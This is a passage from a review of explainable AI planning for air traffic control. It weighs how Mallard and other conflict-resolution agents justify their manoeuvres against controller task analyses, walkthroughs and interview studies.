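Under the first rule, step *s* is necessary if it brings about a condition *p* that a necessary step *s′* requires. Under the second, *s* is necessary if a method *m* produced it by breaking down a necessary task *s′*. The chain of reasons ends at the goal or at a task the user set. In the paper's example, a person asks why a plan for sending a photograph begins by opening the phone's album. The person has to open the album to select the photograph, and select the photograph to press "send by e-mail", which is part of the task of sending it.

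Each explanation is a logical proof from the stored links, so it is correct if the planner is. *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (Bercher, Biundo and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that uses the same kind of planning to help people put together a home theatre.

Mallard stores comparable links. The left turn is part of a lane change, the lane change is a response to the head-on conflict, and the completion of one action often triggers the next. Seegebarth and colleagues warn that explanations based only on decomposition links can be too short to be informative, because most hierarchies have only a few layers. An example is "The aircraft is turning because it is changing lanes."

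Causal links can produce too many explanations. Researchers tested their program on a plan with 26 executable steps and 21 larger tasks, with a limit of two seconds for each step or task. It found between 1 and 8,147 explanations for each, with an average of 961. All were valid proofs, and the researchers left it to future user studies to determine which one to show. Logic alone will not settle that question, as the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that people value some explanations over others even when the theory treats them as equivalent.

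Seegebarth and colleagues call a step "necessary" if removing it would spoil the plan it belongs to, even if a different plan might do without it. Mallard's plans can include steps that fail even this modest test. In the example with the neighbouring route, the eastbound aircraft's later descent is enough to separate it from both of the others, so the lane change no longer serves any purpose.

The log would still link the left turn to the head-on conflict. This is faithful, because Mallard added the turn to resolve that conflict, but it would leave the controller believing that the turn keeps the two aircraft apart. Mallard could detect the redundancy by removing the manoeuvres one at a time and simulating the sector again without each. For a plan with two manoeuvres, this would take two more evaluations.

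### A system with learned levels

Naming the levels of a system's decisions does not by itself give the reasons for them. *An Explainable and Fair Hierarchical RL-Based Alternative Trajectory Proposal Framework* (2025) describes a system for approving drone flights in U-space, Europe's framework for managing drone traffic. At three levels that resemble Mallard's, the system decides whether to approve a flight plan, whether to resolve a conflict by re-routing or re-scheduling the flight, and how to adjust the trajectory. Unlike Mallard, it makes these choices with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

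Someone whose request comes back with a detour could see that the system chose "re-route", but not why a later departure would have been worse. The designers therefore add SHAP, which estimates how much each input raised or lowered the output, and divide the reward into separate parts. SHAP might show that population density strongly influenced the choice. But as Baier and colleagues point out, such scores do not show how an action serves the agent's longer-term aim or how the agent expects to handle the consequences.

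The divided reward may be more useful. If its parts correspond to things people care about, it could show that the detour scored better for the public and worse for the drone's operator. Mallard's ranked list contains no such trade-off. Mallard's advantage is that a person can follow the rule it applied and inspect the simulation that tested the result. The two systems could display the same word based on quite different evidence.

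### What the controller expected instead

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) write in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a trace of the reasoning may be the simplest explanation, but that whether people understand it depends on what they already know. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call an explanation given purely in the planner's terms a "soliloquy". They argue that a plan needs explaining when it looks wrong in the user's model of the task, and that the explanation should correct that model.

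One example is a robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a waste of time. Telling them that the robot can move only with its arm tucked is enough to correct them.

They call an explanation complete if the plan is the best one available in the user's corrected model. If *C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of plan *π* in the corrected model *M*, and *C\**(*M*) is the lowest cost of any plan in it, then the explanation is complete when

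*C*(*π*, *M*) = *C\**(*M*)

No honest explanation of Mallard's redundant lane change can meet this standard. A controller who suggests the descent alone has a better plan, and no true fact about the traffic will make Mallard's look best, so the controller should overrule the agent. The method of Chakraborti and colleagues changes only the user's model, bringing it closer to the planner's, although they mention that a user could negotiate a change to the planner's model instead. Being able to change the planner's model matters in a control room, where the controller may have just agreed something by telephone that is missing from the agent's model.

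*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) deals with users whose model is correct but less detailed than the planner's. In its example, a Mars rover returns to base before going to observe a sandstorm, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight there. The answer rules out the operator's plan by adding one detail, that the rover needs a new battery pack to observe the storm for long enough. The operator, unlike the rover's lead designer, could not make sense of the current pack's serial number.

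By the same reasoning, a controller who expected a descent needs to hear "traffic at 32,000 feet", while an engineer may want the simulated wind and the predicted miss distance. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025), the same three researchers add that showing a user the planner's whole search tree would hardly count as an explanation. They propose giving the user a simplified model in which the answer still holds, and an example such as a sample run. For Mallard, this could mean replaying one failed descent instead of listing 43 simulated plans.

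None of this helps if Mallard never tried the descent. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) proposes turning the user's question into a constraint and planning again. If the controller asks "Why not send the eastbound aircraft down?", the planner looks for a plan that does so, and the controller can compare the results. Each simulation in BluebirdDT takes 18 seconds or more, so replanning may be acceptable when the controller has ten minutes to spare, but not when there are only three.

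The comparison would be true and useful, but it would not faithfully explain why Mallard originally chose the lanes, because Mallard had not evaluated the descent at that point. The display would have to label the result as a check made at the controller's request. If the controller's idea is outside Mallard's library, the check may produce only a refusal. The summary of Roman Barták's invited talk in the proceedings of the HPlan Workshop (2025) describes the same limit in programs that validate hierarchical plans. They can return the decomposition as proof that a plan is valid, but they report an invalid plan without identifying what is wrong with it.

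### Which side is the "same side"?

A faithful reason can still mislead through its wording. The top strategy on Mallard's published list is "Lateral separation (Same side)", which Kent and colleagues describe as "assigning lateral offsets on the same side of centreline". To a controller looking at the centreline on a map, the label seems to mean that both aircraft are in one lane.

The paper's drawings fit only the view from the cockpit. In one, the two aircraft end up in separate parallel lanes, and in another the new instruction is to fly the left lane. The text also gives "both offset left" as an example. For aircraft flying in the same direction, the result is reversed:

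| Offsets, seen from the cockpit | Head-on pair | Pair flying the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | Separate lanes | Same lane |
| One left, one right | Same lane | Separate lanes |

A controller has to combine the label with the conflict class to work out where the aircraft will go. Writing "Eastbound to the north lane, westbound to the south lane" instead would remove the ambiguity for the controller, and pilots could still be told "left". Researchers could easily test the label by showing it to controllers without the drawn paths and asking them to point to each aircraft's lane. Wrong or slow answers would show that the label is unclear, even if the log behind it is faithful. Kent and colleagues do not report whether anyone misread it in their walkthroughs with controllers.

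### Two displays, and what the live one hides

Kent and colleagues propose one display for training and validation and another for live work. The training display includes a view of every planned path in the sector, an inspector for one aircraft's chain of triggers and actions, and a history that users can replay. The history runs from the conflict to its class, the chosen strategy and the altered plan. In a published screenshot, the system has picked out two aircraft whose plans will conflict in about 13 minutes. A lower pane shows one descending through the other's level, and the controller can follow the descent along a timeline.

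The live display shows the proposed paths, the points where Mallard plans to issue clearances, the clearances ready for review, and alerts with suggested resolutions. It shows the reasoning behind the choice of strategy only if the controller asks for it. Kent and colleagues argue that always showing this reasoning would burden controllers needlessly in routine work, when they mainly need to check that the paths stay apart and meet the neighbouring sectors' requirements. This is persuasive for the simple head-on pair, because two paths that move into separate lanes and come back together show the strategy more clearly than the words "same side" do.

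The case for keeping the rationale in a separate view by default is less persuasive when the plan is surprising. A controller who sees the redundant left turn has to open that view, find the right entry and read it while the two aircraft approach each other, and may just accept or discard the proposal instead. The default also weakens one of the paper's main claims, that operators can verify "the strategic rationale behind every intervention", because in live work they would have to stop and look for it.

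The designers could compromise by showing a one-line reason only in unusual cases, such as when Mallard passes over its first-ranked strategy or replaces a plan the controller has already seen. Baier and colleagues treat the timing of explanations as an open question, and Kent and colleagues have yet to evaluate either display with controllers. This rule would rely on Mallard to identify unusual cases. If Mallard misclassified a conflict and its first strategy passed the simulation, the case would count as routine and the controller would not see the reason.

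## Task analyses: do controllers think in these levels?

A controller can check a plan more quickly if it uses steps and categories they already work with. Kent and colleagues argue that Mallard's plans do this, citing earlier research on how expert controllers reason. Much of that research is task analysis, in which researchers observe or question people at work and break down what they do into goals, steps and decisions.

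Mallard's design assumes that experts recognise a type of conflict, choose a strategy for it and then work out the clearances. It also assumes that experts would accept the order of the strategies in its ranked lists. The first assumption has better evidence.

### Expertise among American controllers

Kent and colleagues cite a cognitive task analysis of American en-route controllers by Seamster and colleagues (1993). It reports results from three procedures: problem solving on paper, structured problem solving and performance modelling. From these, Seamster's team derived 13 primary tasks, a model of how experts organise their knowledge, three categories of strategy and a hierarchy of goals. The FAA used the results to decide what its new en-route curriculum should teach and in what order.

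The project's earlier report, *Cognitive Task Analysis of Prioritization in Air Traffic Control* (1992), describes four groups of controllers from all 20 en-route centres in the continental United States, ranging from trainees with no formal radar training to experts who worked as supervisors. Comparing these groups could show what changes as controllers gain experience, and the number of centres makes it less likely that the results reflect one centre's habits.

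The hierarchy of goals supports the general idea that experts' knowledge has levels more than it supports Mallard's particular levels. A controller can have the goal of keeping two aircraft apart, and smaller goals beneath it, without sorting conflicts into anything like 36 classes. The researchers also wanted to improve training, and a structure that helps a trainee learn the job may not describe what an experienced controller does in a few seconds at the radar. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) draws on this and other task analyses to identify where controllers are vulnerable to error.

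### From noticing a conflict to issuing clearances

*Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2022) is a closer match to Mallard. It includes flowcharts of how controllers at Maastricht detect and resolve conflicts. In the first chart, a controller looking at two aircraft compares their flight levels, then checks whether their tracks converge. The controller considers speed, which takes more mental effort, only if both checks leave doubt.

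The second chart covers resolution, and most of its steps have a counterpart in Mallard:

| Controller, in the Delft flowchart | Mallard |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to act now or wait and see | Repair the plan as soon as the simulation contains a conflict |
| Retrieve a routine solution from memory | Classify the conflict and take the top-ranked strategy |
| Judge whether the solution is acceptable | Simulate the sector again |
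| Devise a new solution if no routine one works | Use the emergency manoeuvre and alert the controller |
| Turn the solution into clearances | Fill in the manoeuvre's parameters and triggers |

De Rooij and colleagues describe a mental "conflict resolution library" of standard solutions that controllers build up through training and experience. Choosing a solution from this library takes little effort, much less than devising a new one.

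The largest difference is in the first row. A distant conflict may disappear without action if the wind changes or another clearance moves one of the aircraft, so controllers with time to spare often leave it alone. When they are busy, they prefer to act at once so they can stop monitoring it. Mallard can delay a clearance until its trigger is true, but its published design has no measure of the controller's workload. Its plan may therefore look premature when traffic is light, even though each step is familiar.

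The flowcharts are based on a small amount of observation. The researchers watched two controllers on duty for two hours each and asked about their reasoning when traffic allowed. They also used findings from the literature, and one of the researchers worked at Maastricht. They say that the order of steps varies between people and situations, and that the charts show only the most common flow. They call for empirical validation and planned an experiment in which controllers would solve static traffic situations while researchers recorded their eye movements and use of tools. They had reason to be cautious, because in an earlier simulation, six controllers who could hand individual flights over to automation chose flights in ways the team had not anticipated.

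Two decades earlier, Kirwan and Flynn had studied how controllers resolve conflicts. Their 2002 report for Eurocontrol was part of the work on CORA, a planned assistant that would suggest resolutions. De Rooij and colleagues cite the report's findings that controllers under high workload prefer to act early and use larger safety margins, and that controllers tend to solve conflicts in pairs even when more than two aircraft are involved. Mallard also solves conflicts in pairs.

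EUROCONTROL's *CORA COnflict Resolution Assistant* (2003) sets out experiments to test how solutions should be displayed, rather than inferring this from these strategies. The experiments would determine whether solutions should appear in a fixed order by type or ranked by quality. They would also compare displays at 5, 10 and 15 minutes before a conflict, and three philosophies for dividing the work between controller and computer.

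These questions need experiments because a task analysis can show that a structure is familiar, but not that displaying it improves decisions. A controller who has already noticed that two aircraft are head-on at the same level gains nothing from a label that repeats it. Familiar wording could even do harm if it makes a wrong classification sound plausible.

De Rooij and colleagues suggest that simple rules that mimic controllers reduce the need for complex explanations. If so, showing Mallard's steps becomes less useful as it gets better at imitating a controller. They also say that when a system recommends one of several safe clearances, the controller must quickly understand why it chose that one. An explanation is most useful when the choice is unexpected, but a familiar structure helps least in those cases.

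### How far controllers agree

In *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control*, Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues gave the same conflict to 13 controllers from the Malmö control centre, who had an average of 17 years' experience. Two aircraft were due to cross at a right angle at 36,000 feet, with other traffic 1,000 feet above and below them. After handling the conflict in a simulator, each controller watched a replay that showed where they had been looking, and explained what they had been doing.

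The researchers sorted the explanations into four steps: detecting the conflict, probing for a solution, implementing it and monitoring the result. They had adapted these steps from an earlier model before analysing the interviews, so the study shows that controllers' accounts fit the steps, but not that controllers would have divided the work this way themselves. Some observable events did mark the boundaries between steps. For example, all 13 controllers switched on a separation-measuring tool once they had found the conflict.

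Controllers were most alike in how they detected the conflict, and nearly all mentioned flight levels. They differed more in how they looked for a solution. Twelve mentioned the predicted minimum distance, seven the point where an aircraft would begin its descent, and four the wind. Some said that in light traffic they might not act on a predicted distance of less than 5 miles if they expected the wind to increase that distance. Four wanted to solve the conflict as early as possible, and another four said the timing depended on the traffic and their workload.

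Eleven of the 13 controllers preferred to send an aircraft direct to a later waypoint on its route. Some of this agreement came from the scenario, whose designers had deliberately placed traffic at the levels above and below. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the solutions, and they cite another eye-tracking study in which controllers favoured level changes and headings.

They also point out that much of a controller's skill is unconscious and hard to put into words. The replays helped controllers remember what they had done, but controllers made more statements the longer they spent interpreting the video. Some of those statements may be plausible explanations the controllers worked out afterwards. Software that composes a reason for a decision already made raises the same concern, as does any task analysis based on interviews.

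Guleria, Tran and colleagues in Singapore avoided this problem by recording what controllers did. In *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies*, they gave two controllers the same simulated conflicts at five crossing points. The controllers could turn aircraft but not change their altitude.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved | 612 | 571 |
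| Turned the aircraft farther from the crossing point | 432 (71%) | 248 (43%) |
| Average time left before loss of separation | 6.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average greatest distance off the original track | 11.0 miles | 16.1 miles |
| Average separation achieved | 8.5 miles | 8.8 miles |

The two controllers kept almost the same safety margin in different ways. Controller A usually waited, then turned the farther aircraft behind the other one. Controller B acted earlier, took aircraft further off their routes, and had no strong preference about which one to turn.

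In Mallard's terms, they used the same strategy with different parameters. The experiment allowed only turns, so it can't show whether they would have agreed on the strategy. It does show that agreeing on a strategy is not enough. "Turn one aircraft behind the other" would be familiar to both controllers, but B might still ask why the system had waited so long.

Guleria and colleagues then trained a separate model on each controller's decisions. Each model first predicts which aircraft the controller will turn, then when and by how much, how far the aircraft will go off its route, and where it will rejoin. Each prediction becomes an input to the next. The models identified the right aircraft in 95.1% of controller A's conflicts and 93.7% of controller B's, and their estimates of where the turn began were off by about half a mile on average.

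These figures suggest that each controller was consistent and that B's mixed choices followed a pattern. However, the published list of inputs includes measurements taken from the controller's manoeuvre, such as the distance between its starting point and the conflict. A system would not have these before the controller acted, so the models seem to have been given part of the answer. Guleria and colleagues also tested the models on the same route arrangements used in training.

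Even an accurate model would not confirm that controllers think in Mallard's levels, because a program can predict what a controller will do without representing the decision as the controller does. These models use angles, distances and nearby traffic, and they store no conflict classes or named strategies.

A later study with eight controllers, *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning* (Guleria, 2024), also found distinct personal strategies. The controllers differed most in the direction and size of their turns. But the same circumstances influenced their choices, including how close the conflict was to the sector boundary and which aircraft would reach the crossing first, so Guleria could model a group as well as individuals.

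When controllers later chose between solutions, they picked ones that matched their own strategies in more than 70% of scenarios. The strength of this preference depends on how many options they had. Experiments on strategic conformance, the match between a system's solution and the operator's own, test more directly whether a match affects operators' acceptance of the solution.

If controllers differ this much, one ranked library cannot match them all. Refining Mallard's ranking in response to controllers' comments may produce a compromise that no individual would choose. Personal rankings would complicate handovers, because the incoming controller would inherit manoeuvres chosen to suit a colleague, and the system might propose something different for the next similar conflict. At Maastricht, a controller starting a shift gets a briefing of no more than two minutes before taking over a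 sector.

### NASA's controller agents

Developers have turned controllers' steps into software in two systems. NASA's 2002 air traffic controller agents used a hierarchy of tasks from the Crew Activity Tracking System (CATS), a program for interpreting what human operators do. An agent uses a fixed list of priorities to choose which problem to handle next (Callantine, 2002, *CATS-based Air Traffic Controller Agents*).

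The agents also store plans with conditions, much as Mallard does. For example, if an aircraft is too far behind the one ahead, the agent speeds it up and plans to match the two speeds once the gap has closed. The agent repeatedly checks whether the gap has closed and issues the second clearance when it has.

Callantine wanted the agents to perform consistently with human controllers, but did not base them on an explicit model of human thinking. Some of the agents' priorities came from the software's limitations. A real controller would probably give high priority to an aircraft that was not following its clearance, but the agents ranked this seventh out of eight because they sometimes misidentified such aircraft. These priorities would therefore mislead an operator who read them as expert reasoning.

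Three agents controlled arrivals in neighbouring sectors near Dallas/Fort Worth in nine simulated scenarios. Callantine ran each scenario twice, once with the agents using all their clearances and once with only descent clearances. Every scenario had fewer losses of separation when the agents used all their clearances. The descent-only runs are an easy baseline to beat, because in them the agents issued no clearances to keep the aircraft apart.

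The agents did well in the high-altitude sectors, but the agent in the sector where the arrival streams merged spent so much time on conflicts that it often failed to bring aircraft down to the required altitude. This resembles how an overloaded controller behaves, but Callantine attributes the failures largely to the software's design, which allowed one activity per second.

The 2002 tests did not include human controllers. *Computational modeling of air traffic control* (Callantine, 2005) compared four versions of an agent with human controllers on a simulated task near an airport. The agents came closer to human performance when there were fewer possible clearances and aircraft behaved more predictably. Mallard's fixed lanes should help it in the same way. But similar results can come from different reasoning, so the comparison does not test whether the agents' hierarchy matches a controller's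 thinking.

### A resolver that records rejected solutions

The more recent system is part of AWARE, a European project to build an AI assistant for controllers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes its conflict resolver, which follows fixed rules and does not itself use machine learning. The resolver generates possible manoeuvres for both aircraft, checks each for new conflicts, and ranks those that work.

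Safety ranks first, followed by efficiency, the size of any level change, distance from the conflict and disruption to the route. The developers chose these criteria with advice from air traffic control experts. The resolver applies the same criteria to every conflict, whereas Mallard has a separate list for each class of conflict.

It stores its output in a standard form with answers to ten questions, including which aircraft should manoeuvre, whether the solution is free of conflicts (and if not, why), how long the solution remains valid, and whether the controller must coordinate with another sector.

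In the published example, one aircraft is level at 37,000 feet and another is descending to the same level. They are two minutes from their closest point, where they will be 1.5 miles apart. The resolver tests nine manoeuvres and rejects seven. It records, for example, that climbing the first aircraft by 1,000 feet would put it in conflict with a third aircraft at 38,000 feet. An operator can therefore find the answer to "Why not climb?" in this log, but often not in Mallard's.

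The two remaining manoeuvres send the first aircraft direct to a later waypoint, and the resolver recommends the one that skips less of the route. Both need coordination with the next sector, and the resolver guarantees its solutions for only 30 seconds. A controller would have little time to read the reasons, contact a colleague and issue the clearance before the resolver recalculated.

Pérez-Castán and colleagues tested the resolver on flights over Switzerland and created conflicts by changing when aircraft entered the airspace. Evaluating the manoeuvres in the example took one or two seconds. In November 2025, controllers tried the tool at Malmö, where a pop-up window showed the recommended manoeuvre and they could accept or cancel it with a click. The researchers then interviewed nine controllers from several countries' air traffic services. They report the controllers' views, but no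 measurements of whether the tool or its stored reasons improved decisions.

The controllers described a broadly consistent order of preference. They usually turn aircraft or adjust speeds first and change levels only when that isn't enough. This gives some support to Mallard's published list, which puts a sideways move above a level change. They also said they rarely solve a conflict by climbing an aircraft 1,000 or 2,000 feet, because aircraft at cruising height have little climb performance left. Mallard likewise tries a descent before a climb.

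The agreement is weaker in the details. Mallard first tries a parallel lane, which London controllers do not routinely use today. For an overtake, it starts with speed control or a lane change, but de Rooij and colleagues found that en-route controllers rarely use speed, because aircraft at cruising height can change it only slightly.

The resolver had similar problems. It could not propose headings or speed changes. It also favoured direct routes, which may be unacceptable where aircraft are free to choose their own paths and a shortcut could take them into another centre's airspace. Controllers also gave the example of a tool that lets two aircraft cross 7 miles apart, which is safe but may go against local practice. They would watch such a crossing more closely, so the tool would add to their work. Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that a "one-size-fits-all" solution is inadequate.

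The interviews also raise doubts about how many solutions a system should consider. The controllers said they usually think of several and choose between them, but research that Meyer and colleagues cite suggests that experts usually take the first credible option. Workload may explain part of the difference. De Rooij and colleagues report that busy controllers tend to accept the first satisfactory solution, and some of the nine said they would accept a single proposal from a trusted tool under high workload. Mallard's search stops at the first safe plan even when the sector is quiet.

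## What controllers say in walkthroughs, observation sessions and interviews

A task analysis can show that Mallard's steps resemble a controller's own, but not what controllers think of an agent when they see it. Project Bluebird's researchers have shown their agents to controllers and recorded their comments. Other evidence comes from interviews about the explanations controllers would want from a future system, and from observations of how they treat their current tools.

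### Walkthroughs of Mallard's logic

In a structured walkthrough, developers take an expert through a design one step at a time and ask whether each step makes sense. Kent and colleagues held walkthroughs with working UK controllers and with instructors. They presented the conflict classes and the ranked strategies, went through example scenarios on the simulator, and asked for comments on the manoeuvres' parameters and completion conditions. They also assessed how easily participants could interpret the hierarchical plan.

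The controllers responded favourably, saying that Mallard's logic broadly resembled reasoning they knew from work and that its manoeuvres were sound for the conflicts they saw. Their comments led to several changes in the ranking and the parameters.

Those changes are better evidence of clarity than the praise is, because a controller could hardly object that an entry in a ranked list is too high without understanding the list. But the developers were there to explain it, so the objections show only that a person can explain Mallard's logic to a controller, not that a controller on shift could understand it from the display alone.

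Kent and colleagues do not report how many controllers took part, how many scenarios they saw or how often they disagreed with Mallard. The sessions included no comparison, such as a second group that saw the clearances without the classes and strategies. The developers also did not measure understanding, which they could have done by stopping the simulation and asking controllers what Mallard would do next. The abstract nonetheless presents the walkthroughs, together with the first simulator tests, as an indication that Mallard's behaviour "aligns with expert reasoning".

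Approval is also hard to interpret if every plan the controllers see is reasonable. The developers could mix in some deliberately faulty plans, such as one that labels a crossing conflict as parallel, or one with a trigger that brings two aircraft back to the centreline before they have passed. If controllers approved the faulty plans as readily as the others, their approval of Mallard would be weak evidence in its favour.

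### Watching Hawk and Falcon at work

Procter and colleagues asked controllers to comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. This think-aloud method records confusion as it happens, before observers have had time to turn it into a considered opinion. It suits observers better than working controllers, who need their attention and voices to direct traffic. The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not give the number of participants or sessions.

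Two kinds of display, chosen after discussions with controllers, show what an agent is doing. The first focuses on one aircraft and circles the others that limit what the agent can safely and efficiently do with it. The second draws the agent's plans as lines on the map, though only Falcon has complete plans to draw. For both agents, a scrolling list in the corner shows recent clearances.

A screenshot of both techniques appears in a companion paper by Elhassan Mohamed and colleagues (2026) and in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* (2026). The framework sets out the evidence that the Project Bluebird team thinks it needs before anyone relies on its digital twin. In the screenshot, the subject aircraft, CFE7553, is shown in magenta, and a pink circle marks NJE375A as relevant.

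A circle means different things for the two agents. Hawk circles any aircraft that risks losing separation from the subject. Falcon searches for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies which other aircraft are relevant to it. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those, and so on, before optimising all their plans together. Suppose aircraft A's path crosses B's, and B's crosses C's further on. With A as the subject, Falcon may also circle C, although A and C never come near each other. The circle is faithful, because Falcon planned all three together, but a controller used to Hawk might take it for a mistake.

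The circles did help controllers work out why Hawk behaved as it did. In one case, an aircraft was catching up with a slower one at 12 knots. Hawk had circled the slower aircraft, which the controllers called TomJet, but they thought it "was never really relevant traffic". At that closing speed, an aircraft 10 miles behind would need 25 minutes to come within 5 miles. If both were flying at about 450 knots, they would cover nearly 190 miles in that time and would probably have left the sector.

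The circle let the controllers trace Hawk's caution to a single judgement about how fast a catch-up has to be before it matters, which is specific enough for a developer to act on. But the circle identified only the aircraft. The controllers supplied the reason themselves, and Procter and colleagues do not report checking it against Hawk's rules. Mallard's log would also contain the conflict class, "parallel, level, one aircraft faster", which would confirm that the agent had reacted to a catch-up.

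In another case, Hawk had turned AKK8 off its route and had not sent it back by the time a competent controller would have. "We don't understand why it's still being vectored," one controller said. The controllers had the list of clearances in front of them, but it showed only those Hawk had already issued. A hierarchical plan can also include clearances that have not been issued yet. In Mallard's plan, the instruction to rejoin the route would be shown as pending, and the controller could look up which trigger condition was still false.

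The controllers saw the benefit of Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Hawk showed immediately which aircraft mattered, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Hawk plans only one clearance ahead, but observers could judge from its past clearances whether it seemed to be following a plan. This can mislead them, because a controller who sees two sensible clearances in a row may expect a sensible third, which Hawk has not planned.

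The complaint does not establish that a display should show less, because Hawk and Falcon differ in how they decide and how well they control traffic, as well as in what they show. To isolate the effect of the display, researchers would have to show the same Falcon run to two groups, one with the plans and one without. The complaint is still relevant to Mallard, because its full plan could be just as much to take in, and the class and strategy labels would add to it. The assurance framework advises against showing an assessor every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time, but recommends clearly marking the aircraft that influenced a decision.

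Establishing that such marks are valid is harder than the framework suggests. It describes validity as coming "naturally" from having experts assess the agents' planning. Experts can tell whether they would have chosen the circled aircraft, but not whether the agent considered those aircraft. If a software fault caused the nearest aircraft to be circled regardless of what the agent had considered, experts would often approve, because the nearest aircraft is often relevant.

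Developers can test this without experts by removing a circled aircraft from the simulation and checking whether the clearance changes. The framework also mentions counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Its example is an agent that turned aircraft A because of B, and would not have turned A if B had been 1,000 feet higher. Developers could check a statement like that directly in the digital twin.

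### When a clear display lowers trust

Controllers in these sessions often judged that the agents did not control traffic well, and the display helped them reach that judgement. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can be transparent and safe and still not earn controllers' trust if it does not control traffic to their standards.

In a study that measured only trust, this would count against the display. Suppose a system makes 15 sound proposals and 5 poor ones. Without reasons, a controller accepts 12 of the sound proposals and 4 of the poor ones. With reasons, the controller accepts 14 sound proposals and no poor ones. Acceptances fall from 16 to 14, and the controller's rating of the system may well fall too. But the explanations have succeeded, because they exposed the system's poor control and raised the number of correct choices from 13 out of 20 to 19.

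Trust can also fall too far. One controller described becoming "a lot more negative" when an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, and more negative again when it repeated the failure. That response is sensible if it makes the controller check the agent's early planning, but it becomes a problem if the controller also rejects a sound level change because of the earlier failures. The sessions could not show which would happen, because the controllers only watched and had no proposals to accept or reject.

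### Eleven reasons to want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues noted that controllers in two earlier experiments had preferred displays without explanations, so they asked when controllers would want an explanation at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. The controllers had an average of 7.8 years' experience, and three were instructors. Only three of the eight held a rating for area control, the en-route work that Mallard is designed for. The others handled traffic near airports.

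Each controller spent between two and three and a half hours on a video call. They imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. The researchers then went through eleven goals that an explanation might serve, in random order. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice, whether they would need an explanation, and what it should contain. The answers on nine of the goals were:

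| Goal | Controllers who needed an explanation |
|---|---|
| Write a report on the action and its rationale | 8 of 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts led to different advice | 6 |
| Learn from the system's strategies | 6 |
| Resolve a disagreement with the system | 4 |
| Improve the advice with a small change | 4 |
| Balance several objectives, such as traffic in the next sector | 4 |
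| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 1, and 2 more on demand |
| Follow advice that matches their own assessment | 0, and 1 on demand |

The other two goals were checking that the advice was safe and detecting bias, and the controllers expressed a strong need for explanations in both cases. The example of bias was a system that dealt with higher aircraft before equally urgent lower ones. Several controllers said there had to be a good reason for such a preference, and one suggested that the higher aircraft might be faster.

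The results at the top and bottom of the table partly follow from how the questions were worded. The report-writing goal was to document an action "and its rationale", which requires knowing the rationale. In the last goal, the controller already agreed with the advice.

The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Safety ranked highest, with a median of 1.5 out of 11, followed by trust in an unfamiliar system (3.25) and balancing objectives (3.5). Reports and conversations with supervisors ranked lowest, with medians of 9.25 and 9.5, although nearly everyone needed an explanation for them. Controllers said these tasks were more suited to managers and did not affect the quality of live control. The order is tentative because the rankings did not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.098).

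The study's best-known result is therefore about paperwork, and it supports logging the plan more than showing the rationale on the radar screen. Even for paperwork, a faithful log may not be quite what controllers want. Two of them liked the idea that AI could write a report "in a way that protects me", but a faithful log would be just as likely to show that the controller had rejected a good proposal as that the system had made a bad one.

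With only eight people, differences in the middle of the table are unreliable. All eight needed an explanation for a report, and four needed one when they disagreed with the system, so four people changed their answer in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would match one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. The contrast between writing a report and following advice they agreed with is firmer. Seven people changed their answer in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 64. However, this is the widest gap in the table, and singling out the widest gap makes a chance result more likely.

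The even split over disagreement matters for Mallard because its rationale should be most useful when the controller would have done something else. One controller said that after rejecting the advice they would mostly not need an explanation, and worried about the time needed to analyse the reasoning. Another said that explanations "could completely change" their decisions, especially if the system had found a gap in their own assessment. The difference may depend more on the situation than on the controller. A controller with a workable solution and three minutes left should probably use it, while one with ten minutes has time to check whether the system has detected a third aircraft.

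Explanations also seem to do little to overcome initial distrust. Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation if they doubted the system. One of them argued that distrust would make people sceptical of any explanation the system gave. Only one of the eight wanted an explanation in order to become comfortable with the system.

The controllers are understandably not interested in explanations for advice they agree with, but skipping them can leave errors in the system's data unnoticed. Suppose a system proposes to stop BAW123's climb at 32,000 feet because of a third aircraft at 33,000, and AEU666 is missing from the system's data. The controller has seen AEU666, agrees that 32,000 is the right level, and does not look at the reasons. Once the third aircraft has gone, the system proposes a climb to 35,000 feet, through AEU666's level. A single line naming the traffic behind the first proposal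 would have revealed the error when the controller accepted that clearance.

For live work, the controllers suggested modest displays. One wanted a "Why?" button that showed a short text or highlighted the relevant traffic on the radar. Another wanted to preview the result of accepting the advice, and a third said keywords would be enough. For review after a shift, they wanted more detail, with pictures of the traffic and explanations attached to the radar playback. Kent and colleagues propose a similar pair of displays for Mallard.

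Fennedy and colleagues would also let controllers ask follow-up questions, based on how controllers learn their job. All eight controllers considered explanations very important in training, where instructors pause the simulator, point at the screen and watch how the trainee reacts. Three said that each trainer explains the same scenario differently, and one said that experienced controllers struggle to explain skills that have become automatic. Mallard would have to run a new simulation to answer a follow-up question about an untried strategy.

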